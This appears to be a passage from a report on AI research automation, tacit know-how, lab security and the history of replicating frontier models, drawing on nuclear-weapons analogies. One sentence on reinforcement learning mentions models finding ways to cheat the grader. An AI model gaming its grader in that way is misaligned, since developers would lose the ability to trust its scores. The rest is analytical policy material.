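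Controlled tests show more clearly where AI can replace a researcher. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code run about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast.

In a more open-ended project, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. People chose the problem and the scoring method, but the agents designed every experiment. The result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, as sceptics of small experiments would expect.

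Choosing a direction is harder for AI. Anthropic asked models what to do next at 129 points where a researcher had gone off course. A Claude model acting as judge preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 other points, where the researcher had chosen well, models did better only about 20% of the time. METR's October assessment of Anthropic, as summarised by Globaia, found that AI was useful mainly for assisting people and could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

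### Whether the acceleration sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out in September 2026 whether better AI now speeds up research enough to keep progress accelerating without more chips or people. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

(return to research) × (gain in research effort from better AI) × (gain in AI capability from better algorithms) > 1

They set the first at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both seemed to have tripled each year. They put the third at about 6.5, measuring capability on Epoch AI's index. The second must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means that each additional point on the index, the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, would have to raise research productivity by about 15%.

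The actual gain seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Even if AI has since raised productivity fourfold, as Anthropic's staff estimated, that is only about 9% a point. A gain of 15% a point would have raised productivity more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that progress was not yet accelerating by itself, but that the effect was getting stronger. They do not rule out crossing the threshold soon, because the gain per point may have risen recently and an average over 16 points would not show it.

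Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, examined a different constraint, the chips needed to run AI researchers. In this model, AI takes over research tasks one by one while the stock of chips stays fixed. A lasting acceleration requires fast progress both in the range of tasks AI can do and in reducing the compute it needs for each one. If AI only learns new tasks, the same chips have to cover more work, and if it only becomes more efficient, the tasks still left to humans limit the pace of research.

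The more likely obstacle is making AI more efficient to run. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, and anything below 2 would let progress slow down. The acceleration sustained itself in 49% of simulations, but Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as a probability. The model leaves out compute for experiments, so it can't settle the dispute over σ. If experiments are also a bottleneck, acceleration is harder than in these simulations.

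### AI researchers need chips too

Human researchers are scarce, and a follower can sometimes hire them from a leader. Anyone with a capable model and enough chips can run AI researchers. In August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, or about $150,000 over 250 working days. The heaviest tenth of users each used more than $7,000 a day.

A follower with less compute than the leader can make up for part of the shortage with good staff, and for more of it when σ is higher. Suppose the follower has a tenth of the leader's research compute and an equally large and skilled staff. With equal weights in the CES function, its research effort is 18% of the leader's if σ is 0.5, 32% if σ is 1 and 43% if σ is 2.

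If AI does nearly all the research, and both companies run equally good models on the same share of their chips, the follower has a tenth of the leader's labour as well as a tenth of its compute for experiments. Its effort is then 10% of the leader's whatever σ is, because cutting both inputs to a tenth cuts the output to a tenth. The more research AI takes over, the less a talented staff can compensate for a lack of chips. Anthropic similarly expects that under full automation, the pace of progress would depend on compute and on how quickly AI finds ways to use it more efficiently.

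Real followers could do better or worse than this. They can copy published methods or rent a leader's public model, but the leader may keep its strongest model for its own research. As long as people choose the direction of research, a follower may also lack the skill to choose well, which it can't rent as it can a model.

A moratorium that limits only the largest training runs would let AI researchers keep working. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, it would even help them, because companies could run more experiments near the permitted size if training compute stopped growing while research compute continued to grow. Companies can also move chips easily between projects. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models in August 2026, other models took up about 85% of Astra's lost computing within a week.

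A limit on all AI chips would restrict both experiments and AI labour, but inspectors would have to tell AI-run research apart from ordinary use. Better software would also weaken the limit over time. Tadepalli cites an estimate that algorithmic improvements cut the cost of running AI at a fixed level of performance about 3.2-fold a year. At that rate, the same chips could supply about 33 times as much AI labour after three years. If the compute for experiments stayed fixed and AI did nearly all the work, research effort would roughly double if σ is 0.5 and grow about elevenfold if σ is 2.

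## Unwritten know-how, and how it moves between laboratories

People still choose the direction of AI research and fix training runs that go wrong, and much of what they know is not in any paper. A laboratory that is behind can acquire this skill by hiring someone who has it, or by practising on its own large runs, which takes chips. In the history of nuclear weapons, a lack of such skill delayed newcomers by years but rarely stopped them. Nobody has measured the equivalent delay in AI.

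### Skill that nobody can write down

In *The Tacit Dimension*, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi started from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, most people who can ride a bicycle couldn't write instructions that would let a beginner do it. According to *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (Dennis, 2013), Polanyi had a political reason to stress such knowledge, because it implied that governments could not plan science.

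MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, applied the idea to the atomic bomb. They define explicit knowledge as information or instructions that people can put into words or symbols, and so can store and copy. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that nobody has fully put into words or symbols, and perhaps nobody could, so it passes mainly from person to person.

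Knowledge can be secret without being tacit. A company may hide its settings for a training run, but they are explicit, and a competitor could receive them in one email. To get tacit knowledge, such as the ability to tell from a graph that the run will fail tomorrow, a competitor may have to hire the person who has it.

### The bomb on paper and the bomb in practice

The physicists who planned the first atomic bomb thought producing the uranium and plutonium would be the hard part. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* describes a 1942 plan for the Los Alamos laboratory that had room for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later, about 3,000 technical staff worked there, many of them on practical problems such as casting explosives without cracks or bubbles.

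Later bomb builders started with much more information. A spy gave Soviet scientists a detailed diagram and description of the American plutonium bomb, which they set out to copy. They still had to repeat the calculations and experiments, and took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had. More than 20 British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and after the war they wrote a manual from memory. Britain took five years and ended up with a design different from the American one. Pakistan reportedly received a tested Chinese design and needed several years to master it.

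Sometimes the missing knowledge was a small detail. Iran had everything it needed to make centrifuges for enriching uranium, but many of them destroyed themselves. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) explains that technicians had assembled them with bare hands, and traces of sweat were enough to unbalance them. The remedy, wearing gloves, was easy to explain once the engineers had found the cause.

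MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly 50 current and former members of American weapons laboratories. A new designer with a suitable physics background took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One designer had tried to write a classified textbook on weapon design and given up. The laboratories had simulation programs of up to a million lines, but the designers said it took experience to know when to trust the results.

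MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge several weaknesses in this evidence. Nearly all the later builders also had to produce their own uranium or plutonium, so nobody knows how long the design alone would have taken. Many of the designers opposed a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them an interest in stressing the importance of their own judgement, though the few who favoured a ban did not deny that judgement was important. Other countries' first tests all seem to have succeeded, which is surprising if tacit skill is so hard to recreate. By contrast, the first two bombs from Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, fizzled in 1953 even though its staff could read Los Alamos's documents. They failed partly because the staff had deliberately tried something new.

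A later experiment at Livermore, however, suggests that unwritten know-how is not essential to designing a bomb. In 1964 the laboratory asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design one from public information. The aim, according to documents quoted by Nautilus, was to see whether "a few capable physicists" could produce a credible design. After about two and a half years, the laboratory's experts apparently judged that they had. But the three never had to build the bomb, and the Soviet and British teams had most of their trouble with construction.

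Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a weapons programme slower, more expensive and more likely to fail at first, but probably won't stop it. The need for tacit knowledge also shrinks as people build it into equipment. Laboratories once depended on a technician with "golden hands" to copy DNA by the polymerase chain reaction, but later they could buy a machine to do it.

### The same kind of skill in AI

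The closest thing in AI to a weapons test is a large training run, which costs too much to repeat often and can fail in ways that small trials don't reveal. While Google was training PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model it announced in 2022, the loss jumped on about 20 occasions. Each time, engineers went back to a copy of the model saved shortly before the jump and skipped a few hundred batches of data. This worked, although nobody could fully explain the jumps. The same data caused none when the engineers started from a different saved copy. Google published the remedy, so any later developer could use it. DeepSeek reported that it never had to go back to an earlier copy while training V3.

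Judging which small results will hold up in a large run also takes experience. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* treats "taste", the sense of which research directions are promising, as especially important. It cites a report that doctoral students in computer science at Berkeley develop much better taste during their studies, and that their professors' taste is better still. It leaves open whether the best researchers have a similar advantage over their closest competitors. Even experts at the frontier can misjudge what will work at scale, as Kaplan and colleagues did with the proportions of parameters and data.

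For reinforcement learning, developers need tasks that are hard enough to teach the model something but not so hard that it never succeeds. They also have to notice when a score is rising because the model has found a way to cheat the grader. A data mixture, the proportions of code, mathematics and other text in a training set, can be written down once someone has chosen it, but choosing one for a new model takes judgement as well as trials.

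### What skill is worth in compute

Part of this skill shows up as a lower bill for chips. Suppose a team has a computing budget B and its final training run needs Q operations. The cost depends on four other quantities:

- p is the ordinary rental price of one operation on a chip running at top speed.
- U is utilisation, the fraction of top speed that the team achieves.
- K is the project's total compute divided by the compute of the final run.
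- D is the price the team actually pays, as a fraction of the ordinary rental price.

The final run costs Q × p × D / U, and the whole project costs K times as much. The team stays within its budget if

U / (K × D) ≥ Q × p / B

The left side measures how well the team turns money into useful training. Training GPT-3 took about 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. In 2022, an Nvidia A100 chip at top speed cost about $0.0026 per 10¹⁵ operations, so Q × p was about $816,000. Dividing this by the budget gives the factor the team needs. The table shows one way to reach that factor for each of three budgets.

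| Budget | Factor needed | Utilisation (U) | Total compute ÷ final run (K) | Price paid (D) | Factor reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.82 | 50% | 2 | 0.30 (owned chips) | 0.83 |
| $3 million | 0.27 | 40% | 4 | 0.35 (three-year rental) | 0.29 |
| $10 million | 0.08 | 30% | 5 | 0.63 (one-year rental) | 0.10 |

With $1 million, the team has to own its chips, run them at half their top speed and use half its compute for a successful final run. It can have almost no failed runs, and in 2022 probably only the top laboratories could have done this. With $10 million, the team can rent chips, run them at 30% of top speed and use four fifths of its compute for trials. Four people who had worked on much smaller models might have succeeded with that budget.

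The first team gets almost nine times as much out of each dollar as the third. A factor of 2.1 comes from cheaper chips, which depends more on wealth than on skill. Higher utilisation and fewer trials account for the remaining factor of about 4.2. Gains from this kind of skill are limited, because utilisation can't exceed 100% and K can't fall below 1. The third team could improve at most 17-fold, so practical skill alone could not make up for a hundredfold shortage of compute.

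The formula treats Q as fixed, so it leaves out skill at finding better methods. According to Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, a model with a better ratio of parameters to training text could have matched GPT-3 with about a third of the compute. That saving is almost as large as the one from practical skill in this example. A high K doesn't always mean a lack of skill, because a leader has to run experiments that a follower can skip.

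### What moves when people move

If unwritten skill matters, companies founded by people from leading laboratories should catch up faster than others with the same resources. Many such companies exist, partly because California doesn't enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor.

Former OpenAI staff, including Kaplan, McCandlish and others who had worked on GPT-3 or the scaling laws, founded Anthropic in 2021. The company released its first Claude model two years later and now competes for the lead. But its founders brought explicit knowledge as well as unwritten know-how, and their reputations helped it raise billions of dollars for chips. Elon Musk started xAI in 2023 with researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, and it came close to the frontier in about two years. It also built one of the world's largest clusters, so its progress could be due as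 much to compute as to its staff.

Two other companies had founders just as experienced but far fewer chips. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and Mira Murati, its former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines in 2025. Each company raised at least $2 billion, but neither had released a frontier model by the end of 2025. This fits the view that skill has limited use without compute. However, Safe Superintelligence had said it would not release any products before it had built superintelligence. Thinking Machines was less than a year old, and its first product was a service for adapting other developers' open-weights models.

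Meta's hiring in 2025 tested how much experienced staff could help an established company. After the disappointing release of Llama 4 that year, Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% stake in the data company Scale AI and put Scale's chief executive in charge of a new laboratory. It recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, reportedly offering some more than $100 million. In October 2026 Meta introduced Muse Wonder, which scored 44 on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released a month later, scored 65.

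Despite hiring on this scale, Meta did not catch up with Anthropic in about 16 months. That doesn't prove the recruits brought little know-how, because nobody knows what Meta would have achieved without them. The score of 44 is also for the standard version of Muse Wonder, not the more capable Muse Wonder Full, and Meta has put much of its effort into cheap models and assistants for consumers.

MacKenzie's account of the weapons laboratories suggests another explanation. The people Meta hired from several companies may each have known their own part of the work well without being able to rebuild the organisation around it. In the weapons laboratories, judgement belonged partly to the group, and senior designers reviewed every proposal. Britain's scientists had worked in many parts of Los Alamos, yet they came home with only a sketchy knowledge of how to handle plutonium metal.

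DeepSeek came close to the frontier by another route. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that nobody on the team behind its V2 model had returned from abroad. The team learned by training a series of models on its own chips and by reading what others had published. Laboratories behind the frontier can therefore recreate much of the skill themselves if they have enough compute to practise on.

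### Ideas that fit into a conversation

Explicit ideas move between laboratories even more easily than people do. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, examined how a company could protect its methods and design know-how. A company can keep a model's weights on a few guarded servers, but insights are also in documents, messages and people's heads. Some of the most valuable insights take only a few sentences to explain. Participants in RAND's workshop said that the idea behind the Transformer could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

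The 20 experts consulted for RAND's study worried most about people, including employees who accidentally say too much at conferences or among friends. The study's main remedy is compartmentalisation, which gives each employee access to only part of the research. The study also sets out five levels of security, each for a more capable adversary than the last.

| Level | Adversary | Examples of what the level asks for | Effect on work |
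|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Multi-factor logins, disk encryption | Minimal |
| 2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it, exit procedures for departing staff | Minimal |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Formal compartments, no personal devices for research, monitoring for unusual behaviour | Noticeable |
| 4 | Leading state agencies in routine operations | Isolated networks, soundproof rooms, strict rules on travel, remote work only from approved places | Likely to reshape the organisation |
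| 5 | The most capable states in top-priority operations | Vetted staff, no remote work, living quarters on site, nobody with access to two top compartments | Severe |

The last column reflects expert judgement, and RAND gives no figure for lost output. Experts on both sides mostly accepted that strong security was needed and would be expensive, but they disagreed about whether protecting the insights was worth the disruption. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave that decision to each company, but warn that the fifth level could take years to prepare and might need government help.

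Compartments are particularly awkward in AI because researchers often need to combine findings from different areas. They also make it harder for junior researchers to learn by working alongside experienced colleagues, so a company that guards its explicit knowledge may pass on less of its tacit knowledge to its own staff. Level 4 rules out coding assistants that run outside the company's systems. A leading developer can run its own model internally, but a follower that relies on a rival's model would lose much of its AI labour.

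Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a stolen training recipe helps only a developer with enough compute, data and engineering talent to use it. Leaks therefore help strong followers more than weak ones.

### When a hint is enough

Buck and Anders, in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, doubt that the leading companies have many important secrets left. As evidence, they note that open-weights models are not far behind closed ones, despite having less compute and worse data. But they acknowledge exceptions, such as that OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling law before DeepMind published it, and that OpenAI kept its first reasoning model secret for about ten months. Buck, who works on AI safety outside those companies, guesses that an employee's private information would be worth about as much to him as seeing 2.5 months into the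 future. Employees he asked gave similar answers.

The estimate doesn't measure how much a follower lacks, because Buck was asking what would help him make AI safer, and he already hears a good deal from people inside the companies. Someone can also learn a method in an afternoon but need months of practice to use it well. Buck and Anders add that developers of open-weights models have probably distilled stronger ones, so their methods may be further behind than their models are.

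Knowing that something can be done helps a great deal, even without access to any secrets. MacKenzie describes how Hiroshima turned a modest Soviet research project into a national priority, and how Britain's 1952 test weakened the French belief that only a superpower could build a bomb. The Soviet team also knew that both uranium and plutonium bombs had worked, so it could safely concentrate on plutonium first.

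When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it hid the model's full reasoning but announced that reinforcement learning had produced it. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the idea of a reasoning model as an insight that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer.

DeepSeek could act on the hint because it already had a strong base model, a large cluster and engineers who had trained several models. A hint lowers K in the formula because the follower tries fewer dead ends, but it doesn't help anyone run chips faster or rescue an unstable training run. So a few public hints may be enough for an experienced follower with plenty of chips, while a newcomer still has to learn by practice.

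### Know-how during a halt

A moratorium could stop people from practising on large runs. MacKenzie and Spinardi thought that the skill of designing nuclear weapons might disappear after a pause of perhaps two generations. Some effects appear sooner. When the United States voluntarily stopped nuclear tests for three years from 1958, its laboratories relied more on computer calculations, and one designer recalled that younger staff came to believe the calculations once the "old timers" had left. A halt to large training runs could similarly lead researchers to trust predictions from small ones. But a few years without practice would probably not erase much skill, especially since a lot of it is now in software.

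A halt would also leave experienced researchers looking for other work, and a violator could try to hire them. The United States worried about the same thing with weapons scientists after the Soviet Union collapsed, and paid for programmes to employ them on peaceful projects. Carrigan found that these programmes made slow progress, yet the feared exodus to hostile states never happened. Countries that built the bomb had nearly always used their own scientists, many of whom had first trained abroad. This pattern is less reassuring for AI, because people from many countries already work at the leading companies and could take their skills home.

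A few such recruits could help a violator avoid many failed runs while catching up to today's frontier. Going beyond it would take skills nobody has yet had the chance to learn, and learning them would probably mean training larger models on clusters that inspectors might notice.

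## Attempts by outsiders to reproduce leading systems

Outsiders have tried to rebuild several leading AI systems from what their developers published. Students came close to OpenAI's GPT-2 in about six months, but two years passed before anyone published a deliberate copy of its much larger successor, GPT-3. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, had a close competitor after four months. These delays partly reflect when each group decided to start, so they don't directly measure how hard the work was.

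### GPT-2: free chips and missing settings

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the largest version, which has 1.5 billion parameters, because it feared misuse such as fake news. It then released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model in November (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*). Anyone who wanted the full model sooner had to train a copy. OpenAI had published the design, but not the training code, the full dataset or several important settings.

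In spring 2019, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, tried to reproduce OpenAI's GPT-2. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019) recounts that he had never worked with a Transformer before. A Google programme for researchers lent him a cluster of its TPU chips, which he believed was more powerful than the machine OpenAI had used. He spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money on the project. He had to guess how OpenAI had joined separate texts together and how it had changed the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights.

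In June, Leahy announced that he had replicated GPT-2. OpenAI then helped him measure his model's perplexity, and he published the result in his *Addendum*. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. It is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

| Test text | GPT-2 | Leahy's copy |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText2 | 18.7 | 43.8 |
| LAMBADA | 8.6 | 109.5 |
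| PTB | 36.5 | 202.3 |

Leahy thought his model produced worse text than the smallest GPT-2, which has less than a tenth as many parameters. He blamed his settings and training setup, and believed the faults were easy to fix. He hadn't noticed the problem earlier partly because he had let training text into his test data. He decided not to release the model.

Two master's students at Brown University did better that August, although they had no experience with language models either. *OpenGPT-2* (Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues) reports perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most datasets. Google lent them computing that they valued at about $50,000, close to what GPT-2 had cost. Like Leahy, they rebuilt the dataset by collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to. But they started from the code of Grover, a similar model from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington,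 and kept most of its settings. Both attempts had enough compute, so the Brown students most likely did better because their code and settings had already been tested on a large model.

### GPT-3: a two-year lag and a two-month training run

GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, has more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2. OpenAI published the model's design and the main sources of its training text, but not the weights, the training code or the filtered data.

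In Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier studied how other developers arrived at models similar to GPT-3. DeepMind was quickest, finishing Gopher in December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. Gopher was a better model and used nearly twice as much training compute, but DeepMind was not trying to copy GPT-3. The first published success by a group that set out to replicate GPT-3 was Meta's OPT-175B, released in May 2022, after 23 months. Cottier's estimates for the two projects follow, with 90% confidence ranges for the costs.

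| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All compute, including trials | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Much of the sevenfold fall in the cost of the final run came from better chips. Meta used Nvidia's A100, which could be up to six times as efficient for this work as the V100 OpenAI had used. Meta mostly kept OpenAI's design and settings, so it gained little from new methods. A halt that also stopped the sale of better chips would deny followers this kind of saving.

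Meta began the final training run in November 2021, more than 17 months after OpenAI described GPT-3, so most of the 23 months passed before the run started. Cottier names access to compute as the main obstacle for developers in general, followed by expertise in training large models. Neither explains much of the delay at Meta, which employed many experienced researchers and could easily have afforded $6 million. Cottier thinks Google and DeepMind were held back because they did not appreciate how useful such models would be. The same may have been true of Meta.

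Cottier also estimates that a typical project of this kind spent 16 times as much on compute as on salaries, and that its compute cost 31 times as much as collecting GPT-3's raw training text. But low spending on salaries doesn't mean staff were easy to find, since few people had trained models of this size.

### Meta's logbook

Meta published the notes its engineers kept while training OPT-175B. The company said in *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* that it wanted to help other researchers build on its work and to show how much human effort such training takes.

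The training run described in *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) used 992 A100 chips. Over two months, hardware failures forced the engineers to restart it by hand at least 35 times, and they estimate that it restarted automatically more than 70 times. They took more than 100 machines out of service. For each manual restart, they ran tests to find the faulty machines, then resumed from the last saved copy of the model.

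The loss also shot up several times. The engineers usually lowered the learning rate and restarted from an earlier copy of the model in which certain internal values still looked healthy. They tried a simpler training algorithm but switched back when progress soon stalled. They had already removed parts of the training data that had made smaller models unstable.

*OPT-175B*, a set of notes on the 114-page logbook, calculates that the system was training for 52% to 59% of the run. The calculation uses the highest speed Meta reported, so the true share was probably somewhat larger. Even so, a team that budgeted chip time only for the training computation would have run out long before the end.

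Unwritten know-how helps to solve problems like these, and the logbook recorded some of it. Later teams could read which remedies Meta had tried. They still had to decide which ones suited their own model, because Meta often changed several things during the run and testing each change separately would have been too expensive.

### Whether OPT matched GPT-3

Zhang and colleagues call OPT-175B comparable to GPT-3. With no worked examples in the prompt, it roughly matched GPT-3 on 10 of 16 language tasks and did worse on three. For prompts with examples, they describe the models' average scores as similar in the text but say in a chart caption that OPT-175B lags behind. They also found that it handled direct instructions badly and tended to repeat itself.

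*Why did all of the public reproduction of GPT-3 fail?* (2023) takes a harsher view. It counts both OPT and the later model BLOOM as failures because they did not match the results in OpenAI's paper across a wide enough range of tasks. It suggests several causes:

- OpenAI trained a classifier to remove low-quality web pages, and Meta did not.
- Meta's text collection contained many duplicates and was smaller. It had 180 billion tokens, against about 500 billion for GPT-3, although both models trained on 300 billion. OPT must have seen much of its text more than once.
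- Meta's repeated changes during training may have harmed the model.
- Meta stored numbers in a 16-bit format that can't represent values above about 65,000. Sudden large values can then destabilise training. Google's PaLM used another 16-bit format, bfloat16, which has a far wider range.

These are plausible explanations, but nobody retrained OPT with each fault corrected to see which mattered.

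*The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023), however, compares published results on a shared set of tests and finds that the smaller OPT models trail GPT-3 models of the same size, but the largest catches up. It also reports that small models trained only on filtered web pages matched GPT-3 models of the same size. OpenAI's selection of books and other curated text was therefore probably not an essential secret, at least for small models.

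People disagree about whether OPT matched GPT-3 partly because OpenAI changed GPT-3 after its release. By 2023, people who used GPT-3 through OpenAI's service were using versions trained further to follow instructions. OPT came close to the original model on many standard tests but was much less useful than these later versions. If OPT doesn't count as a match, the lag behind GPT-3 was longer than 23 months.

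### EleutherAI's stop at 20 billion parameters

The volunteer collective EleutherAI started much earlier than Meta, forming in July 2020 to make a public copy of GPT-3 (*EleutherAI*, 2022). Most early members were programmers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. Leahy was one of the founders, and the group first used TPUs that Google lent through the same programme as before.

EleutherAI released models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters in March 2021 and one with 6 billion that June. Its largest model, GPT-NeoX-20B, followed in February 2022. InfoQ (2022) reports that the model's accuracy on several common tests fell between those of OpenAI's Curie and DaVinci, the latter of which was the full-size GPT-3. EleutherAI never trained a model as large as GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters.

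In 2021 EleutherAI clearly lacked the chips to train a model like GPT-3. VentureBeat's *Meet the people trying to replicate and open source OpenAI's GPT-3* reports that the group concluded training one on its borrowed TPUs would take at least two years. The cloud company CoreWeave then offered free use of its hardware in exchange for an open model. In a retrospective that July, EleutherAI (2021) wrote that its code could now handle 175 billion parameters, but that the group was waiting for hardware delayed by a global shortage.

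The cluster that eventually arrived was too small for the original goal. At the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training GPT-NeoX-20B on 400 billion tokens took about 4.8 × 10²² FLOP, less than a sixth of GPT-3's training compute. The run lasted at least eleven weeks, and at the same pace a run of GPT-3's size would have taken well over a year.

The volunteers also had less practical experience than their confidence about the code suggested. According to EleutherAI's next retrospective, getting the cluster's network to work properly took two weeks of trial and error. The run later crashed more than once because the volunteers forgot to move saved copies of the model before the disks filled.

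After the release, several leaders left for other organisations. The retrospective says it was extremely hard to keep volunteers once they had learned skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. By the end of 2022, other groups had released larger models, including one of GPT-3's size. Because EleutherAI had wanted a large model mainly for researchers to study, it no longer needed to train one itself. So a shortage of chips held the project back until 2022, and after that it had fewer people and less reason to continue.

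### BLOOM

One of those larger models was BLOOM, which had 176 billion parameters. BigScience, an international group of researchers brought together by the company Hugging Face, released it in July 2022. French research agencies provided computing time on a public supercomputer. BLOOM trained on 366 billion tokens, which comes to about 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP, more than GPT-3 used.

BLOOM scored lower than GPT-3 in the comparison in *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models*. BLOOM's developers, BigScience, wanted it to cover dozens of languages, so tests in English measure only part of what they wanted. The Falcon paper identifies a design choice as another possible cause, an extra step that rescales the numbers entering the network. *Why did all of the public reproduction of GPT-3 fail?* explains that BigScience added this step after early trials became unstable in a number format with a narrower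 range than bfloat16. The final run used bfloat16, which might have made the step unnecessary. With more experience or more compute for trials, the team might have discovered this before the final run.

A state can supply compute to a group that could not buy it, as happened with BLOOM. Cottier found no publicly known model of this class that academics, very small companies or independent groups developed alone in the two years after GPT-3. Every model he found came from a company that did machine-learning research and had more than $10 million, or from such a company's partnership with a university or state body.

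### AlphaFold 2: a smaller system with expert followers

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. It won the CASP14 prediction contest in November 2020 by a wide margin. At first, DeepMind presented only an outline of the design. Outsiders knew that the system compared related protein sequences, used attention (the core mechanism of the Transformer) and produced the structure directly, but not the exact architecture, loss function or training methods.

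David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, which had come second in the contest, used this outline to build RoseTTAFold. It published the system in July 2021, on the same day DeepMind published its full method. On a measure of how well the predicted shape matches the real one, RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on the contest's proteins and AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2%, according to figures Epoch AI read from a chart. RoseTTAFold performed well, but its score was about twice as far from perfect as AlphaFold 2's.

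RoseTTAFold trained for four weeks on 64 V100 chips. Epoch AI estimates that this took 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, about half of its estimate for AlphaFold 2. The RoseTTAFold estimate assumes that the chips ran at 30% of their top speed, and it appears to leave out the chips' special units for multiplying matrices when calculating that top speed. With those units included, the same 30% would give about 5.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, nearly twice the AlphaFold 2 estimate. The figures therefore don't show whether RoseTTAFold needed less compute than AlphaFold 2.

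AlphaFold 2 took about a hundredth of GPT-3's training compute, an amount within reach of a well-funded university laboratory. The known protein structures were in a public database, and the CASP structure-prediction contest gave everyone a reliable test. Universities also employed many of the world's experts on protein structure, whereas most people with experience training very large language models worked for a few companies.

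Low compute requirements alone did not make AlphaFold 2 easy to reproduce. Two EleutherAI volunteers began a reproduction in January 2021, and the group was still working on it that July. Baker's laboratory, by contrast, had decades of experience with proteins and a strong system of its own to improve.

Matching AlphaFold 2's accuracy took longer. In July 2021 DeepMind released the model's weights and the code to run it, but not the code to train it. A group led by researchers at Columbia University wrote the missing code and used it to train an equally accurate model, OpenFold, from scratch. They released it in June 2022, 11 months after DeepMind's full description and 19 months after the contest.

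### OpenAI's o1: a hint to developers who were ready

When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it attributed the model's performance to reinforcement learning and said that results improved with more training and more time spent on each answer. It did not publish the training method or tasks.

DeepSeek showed a preview of its own reasoning model in November and released R1 in January 2025. By DeepSeek's figures, R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME mathematics problems, against 79.2% for o1, and 71.5% on the GPQA science questions, against 75.7% for o1. Epoch AI says several other developers also followed within months. It also cites an unconfirmed word-of-mouth report that Anthropic reproduced the approach within about two weeks of the announcement.

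DeepSeek already had the main algorithm. It had published group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI announced o1. In GRPO, the model attempts the same problem several times and a grader gives each attempt a reward. The algorithm then works out how much better each attempt was than the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

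Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i. Suppose the model tries a problem four times and gets it right once, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct attempt gets an A of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the correct attempt more likely and those in the others less likely. GRPO saves memory and compute by not training a second large model to judge how well an attempt is going, as other algorithms often do.

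DeepSeek applied this to V3, a model it had finished in December. In one experiment it used reinforcement learning alone, without first showing the model examples of long reasoning, and the model's score on AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek learned from OpenAI's announcement that the approach was worth a serious effort, and it already had most of what it needed to try it.

Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, including the training of V3. Its estimate for o1, 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is speculative and assumes that OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o and that post-training added relatively little compute. If either assumption is wrong, the true difference could be larger or smaller than tenfold.

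### What DeepSeek spent

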